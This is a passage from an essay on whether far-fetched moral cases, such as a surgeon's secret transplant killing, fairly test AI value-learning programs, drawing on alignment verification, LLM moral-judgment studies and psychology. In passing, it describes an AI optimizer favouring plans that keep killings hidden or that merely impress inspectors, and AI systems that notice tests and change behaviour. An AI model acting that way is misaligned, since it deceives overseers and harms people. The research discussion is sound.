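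His remedy is to search less hard. The AI could pick at random from all the worlds that people would find acceptable, most of which are decent worlds not optimized to impress anyone. In the hospital example, if 50,000 plans score above 80, a random choice among them has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being dreadful. Or people could limit the options to the results of 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million futures, few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to be among them. This fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on another AI that optimizes for the same inspection. A search too narrow to find a siren world may also be too narrow to find a very good one.

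Program R shows how this could happen with the surgeon. It gives killing one patient to save five a total of −2 when the risk of discovery is 5%, but +2 if the surgeon falsifies the records to lower the risk to 1%. An AI that ranked plans by R's totals would therefore favor plans that kept the killing secret, and the better it was at keeping secrets, the closer the real situation would come to the far-fetched one. An error the team thought harmless because it affected only impossible cases would then affect actual patients.

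*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky 2008) gives two examples of the underlying problem. One is a story about the US Army that may not be true, since Yudkowsky has seen several versions and never traced it to a source. Researchers train a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network correctly classifies all of another 100 photos they kept back for testing, but it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photos. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather. Their test didn't reveal this because the test photos came from the same days.

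The other example is a real proposal, made by Bill Hibbard in 2001. He suggested that machines could learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that more intelligent machines could then have this as their basic motivation. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful enough AI might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that any machine capable of that would obviously be able to tell a smiley face from a person. Yudkowsky agrees that it could, but he denies that this settles whether a smiley face counts as a smile. The training pictures included no molecular smiley faces, so they fit a concept of smiling that includes such faces just as well as one that doesn't.

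Hibbard has a point, because a machine that had learned about human life in general would have much more to go on than a few labeled faces. But Yudkowsky also gives a moral example that is harder to answer. Suppose someone uses pictures from ancient Greece to train a machine to tell living people from dead ones. Even perfect accuracy on those pictures would not settle whether turning off life support for a patient with catastrophic brain damage is murder. The Greeks had no such patients, and the considerations that make the case difficult would not have changed how anyone labeled the pictures.

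### Verifying values with a few questions

None of this assumes anything about how a program reaches its verdicts. If we make strong enough assumptions about that, a few questions can establish what it will do in untested cases. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a test of whether a robot is aligned with a person, meaning that it always chooses the best available option by that person's own scoring of outcomes.

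Their main theorem assumes that the robot always takes the action that leads to the highest total score under its own scoring, that the score is a weighted sum of features, and that the person and the robot use the same features. The tester then only has to check the robot's weights, w. If the person prefers path A to path B, the tester asks which the robot prefers, and the right answer means that w · (features of A − features of B) is greater than zero. Each answer rules out some possible weights. The tester can stop when every remaining set of weights leads to behavior the person wants.

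In one of their examples, a robot moves around a grid. The person gives 50 points for reaching a green square, takes away 1 for each white square and takes away 50 for each blue square, which represents water. The tester only needs to ask whether the robot would rather go to the green square than visit more white ones, and whether it would rather cross white squares than water. Any robot that meets the assumptions and answers both questions correctly will behave correctly from every square on the grid. Brown and colleagues also prove that if a tester can build any test environment she likes and see everything the robot would do in it, she needs only two environments to verify that the robot is approximately aligned in infinitely many others, provided that these have the same possible states and the same scoring.

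The same approach would work on R and K. Both condemn a killing with a 5% risk of discovery and one with a 20% risk, so their verdicts don't distinguish them. But if the team asks which killing is worse, R ranks the riskier one as worse and K ranks them equally. If the team knows that the program adds up weighted features, it could work out the weights from a few more comparisons with different risks and different numbers of patients. It could then calculate what the program would return about the secret transplant without asking it. These comparisons could replace a great many verdicts. The method would fail, though, if the program also had a special rule for cases with no risk, because no question about a realistic case would trigger that rule.

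Brown and colleagues describe the weighted sum of shared features as their biggest assumption. They also show that exact verification is impossible for a tester who can only ask the robot what it would do in each situation, because it might do something else the next time. In a driving simulation with simulated human preferences that followed a known formula, their best tests distinguished aligned from misaligned robots with 100% accuracy, and one of those tests needed only six questions. A small pilot with real people's preferences produced a test that was 72% accurate.

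Later work still needs assumptions of this sort. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a model of the world guides an agent's behavior, and derive bounds on what the agent will do in environments where nobody has observed it. These bounds are a theoretical limit on what anyone could predict from behavior alone. Santos-Grueiro adds that some AI systems can pick up signs that someone is testing them and change their behavior. Far-fetched cases, such as a secret transplant, seem especially likely to reveal a test because nobody expects to be consulted about a real one.

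### Experiments with language models

Language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, give moral verdicts when asked, though they aren't extrapolation procedures. Researchers have checked whether those verdicts carry over when the cases change.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, started with 2,939 dilemmas that people had posted in early 2025 on a Reddit forum, where strangers tell them whether they behaved badly. Another model rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways that were meant to leave the moral conflict alone. Some versions had only surface edits, such as a different time of day or one sentence fewer. Others retold the story from a different point of view or added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and agreed that every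 one preserved the core conflict. Four models then judged who was at fault, choosing from five possible verdicts: the narrator, the other party, everyone, no one, or not enough information.

Surface edits changed the models' verdicts 7.5% of the time. That is close to no effect, because the models changed their verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when they judged an unchanged dilemma again. Changing the point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, and for 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under every surface edit but changed with the point of view. The prompt format mattered even more. In a separate set of 1,200 dilemmas, the researchers varied whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and where in the prompt the instructions appeared. On average, two of these formats produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

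Some of the flips were small, such as a change from blaming the other party to blaming no one, and they were most common in ambiguous cases, where thoughtful people might also waver. All four models were out of date by the time the study appeared, and newer ones may be more consistent. Even so, the results are a problem for anyone who wants to rely on a record like 200 out of 200. The team wrote only one description of each case. If its program resembles these models, it might have matched fewer judgments had the team told the stories in the third person, and different wording might have changed its verdict on the surgeon.

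The team's descriptions could also have made the program look better than it was. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) criticize most tests for giving models scenarios in which the morally important features are easy to spot. They scored models and people on several skills, including picking out those features, weighing them, and noticing when information is missing. In a second experiment, they wrote new scenarios and buried the important features among irrelevant details. Several models then did significantly worse than people at finding what mattered, reversing the pattern in the first experiment. Someone who describes a dilemma in a tidy paragraph has already decided what is relevant, and deciding that is a large part of the difficulty in a real hospital.

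*MoralReason* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from training models to apply a moral theory to unfamiliar situations. Its dataset pairs 680 highly ambiguous scenarios with examples of how a utilitarian, a deontologist (who judges acts mainly by duties and rules) and a virtue ethicist would reason about each. The researchers rewarded the model both for reaching the decision the theory recommends and for reasoning in the theory's terms. On scenarios unlike those in training, the model's normalized score for agreement with the theory rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology.

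So a model can learn something more general than a list of answers, at least when its trainers tell it which theory to apply. But the team doesn't know which theory it should want the model to learn. A model that had learned utilitarianism perfectly from realistic cases would also apply it to the secret transplant case and approve of the surgeon. The training would have carried over as intended, but people would still be just as sure that the surgeon had done something terrible.

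## Whether far-fetched cases are fair tests

A defender of the program can reply that the secret transplant case isn't a fair test. No surgeon will ever be certain that five transplants will succeed and that nobody will find out, so perhaps the program's verdict on such a surgeon doesn't matter. If this reply works, it rules out the case as a test even if people judge it correctly.

Philosophers make such cases strange to separate factors that occur together in real ones. Someone who condemns a killing in a real hospital may be reacting to the killing, the risk of discovery, or both. The secret transplant case removes the risk. A chemist similarly keeps the temperature constant to find out what a catalyst contributes.

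Brun (2017), in *Thought Experiments in Ethics*, separates a story and the judgment people reach about it from the arguments that use that judgment. He sorts the arguments by their purpose. Some only illustrate a principle or make it more persuasive. Heuristic ones help find the factors that matter. Thomson, for example, kept changing the trolley story, giving the switch to a bystander instead of the driver, to find out which changes affected her judgment. Epistemic ones support or refute a claim.

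The team could use the secret transplant case heuristically, to learn whether its program is R or K. Brun notes that unrealistic cases become necessary when rival theories have the same implications for all the realistic ones, as these two programs do. Even someone who thinks far-fetched cases prove nothing about ethics could accept this use, since it only shows what the program would return. The dispute is over the epistemic use, in which people's condemnation of the surgeon counts as evidence that the program is wrong.

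### The scope of a moral theory

One argument against the epistemic use has four steps:

1. A moral theory covers some range of situations.
2. A case can count for or against the theory only if it falls within that range.
3. People need moral theories to guide what they do in this world.
4. So a case that could not happen in this world cannot count against a moral theory.

Jakob Elster examined this argument in a 2011 article on how outlandish imaginary cases can be. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson defends the second step, which he calls the scope criterion. If a moral theory covers only human beings, a story about creatures that differ from humans in some way crucial to the story can't refute it, just as studying butterflies can't refute a theory of how birds fly.

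As Hansson says, the scope criterion is hard to deny, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it without the third step, which fits only some theories. The philosopher R. M. Hare wanted practical principles to guide people to the right choices in the actual world, and unrealistic cases are irrelevant to such principles. But Brun notes that these cases remain relevant to deeper principles and to definitions of moral terms. If someone defines rightness as the approval of informed and impartial judges, nothing in that definition limits it to hospitals as we know them.

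Hansson thinks it is respectable to explore a theory as if it covered everything imaginable, and equally respectable to restrict it to humans in circumstances that we have no strong reason to think impossible. He objects that philosophers usually take the unlimited scope for granted, and he asks them to state a theory's scope and preferably justify it. This is good advice for the team too, because a team that set the limit after seeing the verdict could escape any counterexample. If the team announced before testing that the program was only for killings with at least a 5% risk of discovery, the secret transplant case would not count against the program.

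Hansson also warns that a feature added to make a theory more plausible in unrealistic cases may make it less plausible in real life. Suppose the team wants its program to permit torture in the ticking bomb case, where an officer knows that only torture will reveal a bomb about to kill thousands. The team adds an exception for officers who are certain. Real officers are hardly ever entitled to be certain, but many will feel certain, and the program may then permit torturing someone who knows nothing. This is a good reason to be slow to change a program to fit a far-fetched case, but it doesn't show that the program's original answer was right.

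Limiting the scope also leaves one problem unsolved. Under R, the only reason a nurse in a realistic case shouldn't kill the visitor is that somebody might find out. Most people would consider that a terrible reason, even in a real hospital, where the risk of discovery is real. The secret transplant case makes this fault easier to see, but R has it in ordinary cases too. A team can ignore the fault only if it wants just correct verdicts from the program, not explanations of them.

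### From the story to a real hospital

Social scientists say an experiment has internal validity if the result comes from what the experimenter changed, and external validity if the result also holds outside the laboratory. Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, gives the example of researchers who digitally alter the hair color in a candidate's photograph and find that this slightly changes how willing people are to vote for the candidate. Even if the experiment is faultless, hair color might make no difference in an actual election, where voters know much more about the candidates. James Wilson applied this distinction to philosophers' thought experiments in 2016.

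Dowding thinks that the more fantastic a story is, the less internal validity it has, because the author leaves too much unspecified. In one of Thomson's stories about abortion, seeds drift through the air and grow into people if they take root in somebody's carpet. Readers may disagree about whether the homeowner is allowed to pull one up, but they may also disagree about whether something that grows from a carpet is a person. The secret transplant case is much better specified, since everyone knows what a surgeon and a patient are. Its weakness is that it stipulates that nobody will ever find out, and a reader who can't quite believe this may still be condemning the risk of discovery.

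The argument about external validity also starts from the certainty built into these stories. Nothing in real life is certain, and the factors a story leaves out may change the importance of the ones it keeps. So a correct judgment about the story may be wrong about even the most similar real situation. Dowding illustrates this with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's story of a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. A philosopher who accepts these details might conclude that they did nothing wrong. But Dowding gives the story zero external validity, because that conclusion wouldn't apply to any actual siblings, whose contraception can fail and who may not keep the secret.

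This is a strong argument against drawing practical lessons directly from far-fetched cases. Even if the surgeon in the secret transplant case acts rightly, it doesn't follow that any real surgeon may do the same. But the team is comparing the program's verdict on the story with people's verdicts on the same story, not drawing lessons for real hospitals, where the program's verdicts already match people's. The program's verdict on the story could be wrong whether or not the correct one applies to any other case.

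External validity matters again if someone argues that the program's mistake about the surgeon makes it untrustworthy in everyday cases. This argument needs a reason to think that the same fault is present in both. Dowding notes that the principle of the lever assumes a rigid beam without friction, but an engineer can add the friction back in and calculate the error. Few moral stories can be corrected in a similar way, but R can. It subtracts the same one point for killing the visitor in the secret case and in a real hospital. So if one point is too little, R undervalues the visitor's life in everyday cases too, and the risk of discovery merely keeps this from affecting the verdict. A team that doesn't know how its program works can't make this calculation.

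### Factors that matter only in some settings

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy objects more generally to arguing from imaginary cases. In *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, he contends that it is hopeless to extract a principle from an imaginary case and apply it to a real one. The real case can share every feature that explained the judgment about the imaginary one, yet differ in some further way that requires a different judgment. On this view, an imaginary case shows only how important a feature *can* be, and perhaps is in the real case.

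Two stories by the philosopher James Rachels show why this worry is serious. Smith drowns his six-year-old cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Smith and Jones seem equally bad, and Rachels inferred that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He used this conclusion against the American Medical Association's policy, which allowed doctors to let some patients die but never to kill them.

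In *Fanciful Examples*, Stoner and Swartwood (2017) use a pair of stories by Philippa Foot to challenge this inference. A rescuer is driving to save five people from the tide. If she passes a man who also needs help, she may drive on and let him die, but if he is trapped in the road, she may not run him over. The difference between killing and letting die seems to matter a great deal here, although it didn't seem to matter in Rachels's bathroom case. Stoner and Swartwood follow Shelly Kagan, who in 1988 identified Rachels's mistake as assuming that if a factor makes a difference anywhere, it makes a difference everywhere.

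Dancy's objection therefore works against anyone who takes a principle from one strange case and applies it everywhere, but it works less well against more modest uses of such cases. Brun replies that an argument from analogy can support a conclusion without proving it. And a counterexample doesn't need to supply a principle. If someone claims that an act is right whenever the program approves of it, one wrong act that the program approves of refutes the claim, even if the feature that makes the act wrong doesn't matter in any other case.

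The objection is also a reason to doubt the program. Suppose that killing the visitor counts for only one point when other people could discover it and hold the surgeon to account, but for nine points when nobody could. R would then be correct about every realistic killing of this kind, because it would subtract the right amount. In the secret case, it would still subtract only one point, and so approve of a seriously wrong act. Anyone who thinks that moral factors interact in this way should expect such mistakes from a program that learned its weights from realistic cases. So Dancy's view gives the program's defenders no reason to believe its verdict on the surgeon, though it makes it harder for their critics to say what the verdict shows about ordinary cases.

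### Limits on which cases to admit

Some philosophers would accept strange cases up to a point. Thaler (2016), in *Unhinged Frames*, distinguishes cases that are far-fetched but possible for us, here and now, from cases that are barely conceivable. He considers only the first kind relevant to political theory, because the second kind have lost their connection with the world as we know it and so can't help anyone decide what to do.

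It is hard to say which side of this line the secret transplant case falls on. A surgeon could kill a visitor and might get away with it. He couldn't be certain of that, but the clash doesn't depend on certainty. If the chance of discovery is one in a million, R's total is 4 − 1 − 0.0001, or 2.9999, and R still approves. Most people would surely still condemn the killing. A rule that excludes strictly impossible cases would leave the team with nearly the same problem.

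Walsh (2020), in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments in Applied Philosophy*, starts from a puzzle about harm. If a couple waits a year before conceiving, a different child will be born. Many philosophers conclude that waiting can't have harmed that child, who would not otherwise have existed. Walsh argues that they can maintain such claims only if they rule out certain bizarre cases, and he outlines a way to distinguish admissible cases from inadmissible ones. A story in which the same child is somehow born a century later would be an obvious candidate for exclusion.

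There may be good grounds for excluding that story, if facts about conception are part of what makes someone the person they are. But grounds for excluding a case have to be independent of the claim that the exclusion protects, so the team can't exclude the secret transplant case just because it makes the program look bad. The team could exclude a story that contradicted itself or removed something people need to apply the word "right" at all, but the secret transplant case does neither.

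### Why a good example need not be realistic

Stoner and Swartwood argue that fancifulness is not itself a defect. They defend imaginary cases as part of wide reflective equilibrium, where an author uses a case to show readers that two of their own beliefs conflict. A good case, realistic or not, has to meet three criteria:

1. Most people in the intended audience can form a definite belief about it.
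2. They still find that belief credible after some reflection.
3. The belief really conflicts with the one that the author wants to test.

Stoner and Swartwood illustrate the first criterion with one of Derek Parfit's cases that fails it. A parent and child are trapped in collapsing wreckage beside a woman called Black. The parent could save the child by using Black's body as a shield, which would destroy one of her legs. The parent could also save their own life by destroying the other, but saves only the child. Stoner and Swartwood have no idea what to think of this. Another case is stranger but much simpler. A huge seven-legged creature with a snout gets out of a spaceship and asks the way to the library. Anyone can see that it would be wrong to kill it to find out how it tastes, so the case works well against the belief that only members of the human species matter morally.

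The second criterion excludes another of Parfit's cases, a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. It is very hard to imagine being this man. He seems irrational at first, but on reflection he might instead be callous toward a Tuesday self he regards almost as a stranger. Rachels's bathroom stories fail the third criterion when he uses them against the American Medical Association. Its members could agree that Smith and Jones are equally bad and still think it is worse for a doctor to kill a dying patient than to let one die.

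This shows that nobody can dismiss a case just by calling it fanciful. But Stoner and Swartwood go a little too far in concluding that fancifulness has little or nothing to do with whether a case succeeds. They admit that the man on Tuesdays is hard to imagine because he is strange, and Dowding is right that fantastic stories tend to leave more unexplained. So strangeness is a good reason to examine a case more carefully before relying on it.

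The third criterion is especially useful to the team because condemning the surgeon in the secret transplant case conflicts with the belief that the program is right about every possible act, but not with the belief that a hospital ethics committee would make fewer mistakes if it consulted the program. The case clearly meets the first criterion, since nearly everyone condemns the surgeon without difficulty. Whether the condemnation is credible on reflection depends on what produces it, and experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway judgments about imaginary cases.

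Critics complain that people's reactions to fantasies are the wrong data for a moral theory, as if a biologist pointed an electron microscope at cartoons of insects. Stoner and Swartwood reply that the reactions only reveal tensions among a person's beliefs and aren't data about the external world. That answers the complaint, but a tension between two beliefs doesn't show which of them is false. Dowding reaches a similar conclusion. If morality were analytic, meaning that moral truths followed from the meanings of words, one case could refute a theory as decisively as a counterexample refutes a supposed theorem. Otherwise, the secret transplant case is a strong but not decisive reason to doubt a theory that approves of the surgeon.

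### The trolley method

Guy Crain, in *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy* (2023), raises three objections to what he calls the trolley method. Trolley cases involve high stakes, whereas most moral decisions concern small matters. Their characters are anonymous, so readers unwittingly fill in the missing details and imagine a typical moral agent who is unlike a great many real people. Trolley cases also misrepresent how people decide, because people seldom face a decision at a single moment with a complete list of options.

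*In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood 2025) answers that such cases aren't supposed to resemble real decisions. A randomized trial of a cancer drug doesn't resemble a conversation between a doctor and a patient either, but it improves the beliefs the doctor brings to that conversation. The paper also addresses the objection that the people in these cases are anonymous by rewriting the transplant story around Sara, a 37-year-old divorced mother of two with student loans and a difficult relationship with her parents. These details are obviously irrelevant to whether Sara should murder a bystander to save five patients.

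The reply about anonymity seems right in this case, since it is hard to think of any detail about the surgeon's upbringing that would excuse him. The comparison with a drug trial is less reassuring, because a drug may work in a trial and fail in patients who are older or sicker than the volunteers. Doctors still have to ask whether the result carries over, which is the problem of external validity again.

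In discussing high stakes, Stoner and Swartwood point to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers her the remaining one. Many people think switching makes no difference. But if there are 100 doors and the host opens 98 empty ones, it becomes obvious that she should switch, because her first guess had only a 1% chance of being right. The same reasoning shows that with three doors, switching wins two times in three.

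Extreme cases can clear up ordinary ones, as this example shows. But it works because the same laws of probability apply to three doors and to 100, and nobody disputes that. Dancy and others do dispute whether the same moral considerations have the same importance in a secret killing and an ordinary hospital decision. Crain's complaint about high stakes is most useful to the team as advice about which cases to include, because a program could be right about every runaway trolley and still give bad advice about whether to tell a colleague that her work is poor.

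### Impossible, rare and future cases

Whether the team can limit the program's scope also depends on why a case seems far-fetched. Some cases are impossible. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more well-being than anyone else from whatever it receives that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Dowding points out that the example needs precise comparisons of different creatures' well-being, so someone who thinks such comparisons make no sense can deny that the monster is possible. A program that only advises people will never have to advise them about the monster.

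Other cases are merely rare. Runaway trolleys occasionally kill people, and the only doctor at a polar research station might have a far better chance of hiding a killing than any surgeon in a city. Any theory that claims to guide people in this world has to cover rare cases, because the people who face them need guidance too. The team can reasonably spend less time on such cases, but it can't call them unfair tests. They may also stop being rare if an AI uses the program to choose plans, since R would favor plans that keep killings secret.

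Some cases that nobody faces now may arise later. Suppose a technology could copy a person's mind, including its memories and plans. A man might make a thousand copies of himself the week before an election, and they might all ask to vote. Or he might pay for one copy to do his work and want to delete it at the end of the week. Hansson observes that examples with copied minds are irrelevant to a concept of personal identity that covers only the kinds of creature we know. He also quotes the philosopher W. V. Quine, who doubted that words have any logical force beyond what our past needs have given them. We have never needed to apply the word "person" to a thousand people with the same childhood memories.

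Hansson is wary of arguing from the mere possibility that a technology will arrive. In 1969, some people feared that a newly reported substance called polywater would convert all the water on Earth and destroy all life. The properties claimed for it were chemically implausible, and it turned out not to exist. Almost any action could conceivably lead to disaster, so nobody can act on every such possibility. But asking the program about copied minds takes little effort, so the team needs much less evidence to include the case in a test than a government would need to pass a law about it. Hansson's warning matters more if the team redesigns the program to get such cases right, because the changes might make it worse at judging cases that people already face.

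If the program only advises a hospital committee on ordinary dilemmas, the team can publish that limit in advance, and the secret transplant case is no longer a reason against using it. This is easy to accept on the detecting reading, since an instrument can be useful within a limited range. The committee still needs a way to notice when a case falls outside the limit, including the unusual case at the polar station.

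The limit isn't available to someone who claims that the program's approval, correctly worked out, is what makes any act right. If she limited her definition to cases where the risk of discovery is at least 5%, she would have to explain what makes acts right or wrong when the risk is 4%, and why the nature of rightness should change below 5%.

Defenders of a procedure like CEV can't dismiss far-fetched cases on the grounds that they won't arise, because the AI that carries out the procedure could change the world it is meant to guide. If the AI's models of people were detailed enough, it would have to consider whether it was already running copies of them and whether it would be acceptable to delete those copies when the extrapolation was finished. The copying case is therefore a fair test of CEV, even if people's first reactions to it deserve little weight because they have so little experience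 of copied minds.

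## How reliable intuitions about unrealistic cases are

Some people who condemn the surgeon may not really believe the killing will stay secret. Experiments can help show how common such doubts are and what else distorts judgments about unrealistic cases.

Psychologists have studied such judgments mostly with sacrificial dilemmas, stories like the footbridge case in which the death of one person would save several. Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014), in *Revisiting External Validity*, worry that these stories lack realism. Readers may find them funny or not take them seriously, most people never face anything like the events they describe, and the stories may not prompt the thoughts and feelings that a real emergency would.

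### Whether people believe the story

Readers of the footbridge story must believe that a man's body will stop a runaway trolley. Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019), in *When skeptical, stick with the norm*, tested whether such doubts affect moral judgments. In two experiments with 417 people, they compared plausible and implausible versions of the same dilemmas, with the same actions and stated consequences. People sided with the rule against killing more often when the version was implausible. This may be because a reader who doubts that the killing will save anyone sees less reason for it, or because a contrived story makes people feel pressured and resist. In the first case, the reader could be giving a good answer to the story as she understands it.

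Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022), in *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, measured the doubt directly. In one story, the reader runs a hospital department in eastern France. Five new Covid patients need oxygen, and the only way to save them is to take the tank from a patient in critical condition, who will then die. Another version replaces the virus with contaminated water and the oxygen with antibiotics. In an experiment with 320 students, some also read explicit assurances that the plan was certain to save the five and that nothing else would work, with reasons (for example, the patients would not survive a transfer).

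Even with these assurances, the students rated the chance that the plan would save the five at 4.87 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6. They rated the plausibility of there being no better option at only 3.12, although they had just read that there was none. Without the assurances, the averages were 3.56 and 2.20. So spelling out a stipulation makes people believe it more, but they still doubt it a good deal. The ratings may exaggerate their doubt. A student can accept for the sake of argument that the oxygen will work, but think about actual hospitals when asked how probable that is.

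It is less clear how much the doubt matters. The assurances made students more willing to say they would take the oxygen, but had no detectable effect on how appropriate they thought taking it would be. Körner and colleagues did find an effect on moral judgments. In the French study, the assurances explained only about 2% of the variation in the students' answers, so even where doubt has an effect, the effect may be small.

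Carron and colleagues also found that making a story more realistic need not change people's moral answers. In their first experiment, with 140 people, readers of the Covid version rated the chance that the events could happen at 5.30, compared with 4.40 for the version about contaminated water. The two groups' moral answers did not differ. Whether a story resembles the news seems to matter less than whether people think the plan will work. But both versions took place in a hospital and everyone read them during the pandemic, which may have hidden a difference.

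Kneer and Hannikainen (2021), in *Trolleys, Triage and Covid-19*, reached a different conclusion from similar experiments in the United States. In May 2020, they asked 487 people about matched pairs of stories. In one pair, someone can redirect an oxygen tank from a hospital with one Covid patient to a hospital with five, or redirect a fire truck from a small house fire to a larger one. Among people judging their first story, 87% said the oxygen should go to the five patients, and 65% said the truck should go to the larger fire. In the other pair, the one victim is already getting help. In that pair, 53% favored disconnecting the patient's oxygen and 64% favored pulling the firefighters away from the small fire, a difference that could be due to chance.

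Kneer and Hannikainen attribute the support for redirecting the oxygen to the realism of the hospital story. But if realism generally made people more willing to sacrifice one for five, both hospital stories should have gained support, and only one did. Carron and colleagues add that Kneer and Hannikainen never asked how realistic people found the stories. An earlier experiment by Kneer and Hannikainen, with 906 people in nine states, also casts doubt on their explanation. In April 2020, New York had 114 confirmed cases per 10,000 residents and North Carolina had about five, so rationing oxygen presumably felt much more real to New Yorkers, but local case rates made no detectable difference to people's answers.

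The story about disconnecting the oxygen is the closest of these to the secret transplant case, because it involves taking something from a patient who already has it. It is also the one story in which a realistic setting did not increase support for the sacrifice.

### When the choice is real

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) had people make an apparently real choice between giving a very painful electric shock to one mouse or to five. According to Carron and colleagues, 84% of the people who faced this choice shocked the single mouse, but only 66% of those who considered a hypothetical version predicted that they would.

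Other methods have given similar results. Gold and colleagues told people that their clicks would decide whether five children or one would lose meals at an orphanage in northern Uganda. More people acted to protect the five children than said they would act in a standard trolley story. The comparison is imperfect because losing a meal is much less serious than being hit by a trolley. In one virtual reality study, 90% of people diverted the trolley, about the same share as approve of diverting it in written scenarios. Several other studies found people more willing to sacrifice the one in virtual reality than in written scenarios, though participants may have treated the simulation as a video game.

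Being willing to do something differs from judging it right, so it may not help the program's defenders that people seem to object less to sacrifices when they have to make the choice themselves. When Carron and colleagues asked the French students whether they would make the sacrifice, the average response was 3.97 out of 6, compared with 3.47 when they asked how appropriate it would be. Pölzler and Paulo (2021), in *Thought experiments and experimental ethics*, point out that even if most people refused to push the man off the footbridge, pushing him could still be morally required. By the same reasoning, the surgeon could be wrong to kill the visitor even if most people in his position would do it. Also, knowing that somebody would shock a mouse to spare five others tells us very little about whether she would cut up a patient.

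Kneer and Hannikainen found a hint that people also judge realistic stories from different motives than strange ones. People with more empathic concern were slightly less inclined to permit the sacrifice in traditional dilemmas, but slightly more inclined to permit it in the hospital stories. The correlations were −0.09 and 0.09, so empathy accounted for less than 1% of the variation in either. If larger studies confirmed the pattern, it would suggest that people think mainly about the harm to the victim in strange stories, but also think about those who need saving in realistic ones.

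### Changes that should make no difference

A person's verdict on a case is unreliable if it depends on which other case she read first. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviews experiments on order and other apparently irrelevant factors. It finds that order doesn't change people's verdicts on some cases, but that verdicts on borderline cases are easier to shift. Many of the studies were small, such as one with 25 people in each group, and there are signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The survey's author still thinks the order effect is probably real.

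Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study, the largest in the survey, included 324 philosophers, 753 other academics and 1,389 people outside universities. They found order effects in all three groups, so professional training evidently doesn't make people immune to them.

The survey also describes a ratchet, in which an earlier story can make people stricter about a later one but not more lenient. Kneer and Hannikainen's results don't fit this neatly, because people who first considered redirecting the oxygen tank were then more willing to redirect the fire truck than people who started with the fire.

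There is less evidence on wording. In 1993, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen told some people that throwing a switch would result in one person's death and that doing nothing would result in five deaths. They told others that throwing it would result in five people being saved and that doing nothing would result in one being saved. The outcomes were identical, but people's answers differed considerably, in both a group of 361 and a group of 60. In research on other subjects, some framing effects have disappeared once people got a fuller description of the problem, so the team should at least state who lives and who dies.

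The most colorful findings, which suggested that feeling disgust changes people's moral judgments, have held up worst. In a 2005 experiment, Wheatley and Haidt hypnotized people to feel disgust when they read a particular word, then had them judge Dan, a student council representative who picks discussion topics that appeal to both students and professors. Some people condemned him, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something". Later researchers tried bad smells, unpleasant film clips and hand-washing. But the small studies report much larger effects than the big ones, which is what one would expect if small studies that found no effect went unpublished. Several attempts to repeat the experiments have failed, and the survey concludes that the evidence does not support a real effect of disgust on moral judgment.

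Order and wording are therefore better reasons for caution than disgust is, and they matter most where people are torn. People aren't torn about the secret transplant case. If nearly everyone condemns the surgeon, the team can expect most of them to do so whichever story comes first. But a stable judgment can still be wrong, as most Americans' judgment about interracial marriage was in 1800.

### The argument from unfamiliar problems

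The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene has a more general reason for distrusting judgments about strange cases. He calls a problem unfamiliar if it is one "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience", and he thinks that fast, intuitive judgments about such problems are unreliable. Butterfill, in the lecture *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, reconstructs the argument in six steps:

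1. People reach ethical judgments through faster and slower mental processes.
2. The faster processes are unreliable in unfamiliar situations.
3. So we should not rely on them in unfamiliar situations.
4. When philosophers rely on a premise that they have not inferred from anything else, they are relying on faster processes.
5. The cases and principles that philosophers consider involve unfamiliar situations.
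6. So premises of this kind, whether about particular cases or debatable principles, cannot be used in ethical arguments that aim at knowledge.

Butterfill supports the second step with a comparison to physics. People are good at predicting how a ball will leave a straight tube, but many expect a ball that leaves a curved tube to keep curving. Some such mistakes persist even in experts, because a fast process must give up some accuracy. Evolution would have favored processes that got common and important situations right. Humans were hunter-gatherers for about 12,000 generations and have had cities for only about 240, so one might expect good intuitions about sharing food in a small band and poor ones about climate change or runaway trolleys.

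In 2010, the psychologist Robin Hogarth proposed a similar rule, which is to trust an intuition if the person's past experience is representative of the situation and came with plenty of valid feedback. A chess player soon finds out that she has made a bad move, but people who condemn the surgeon won't find out in the same way whether their judgment was right. People don't find this out about breaking a promise either, unless other people's anger or their own regret counts as feedback. If anger and regret don't count, Hogarth's rule undermines the 200 realistic judgments as well as the one about the surgeon. If they do count, people have had a lot of feedback about betrayal and killing, and some of it may carry over to the surgeon case.

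In notes to the lecture, Butterfill gives two reasons to accept the fifth step. The first is that philosophers are interested in fine distinctions and edge cases, which makes them more likely to stray beyond what anyone has learned. The second is that if fast moral judgments have built-in limits like those of fast judgments about physics, even a case that looks ordinary may be unfamiliar.

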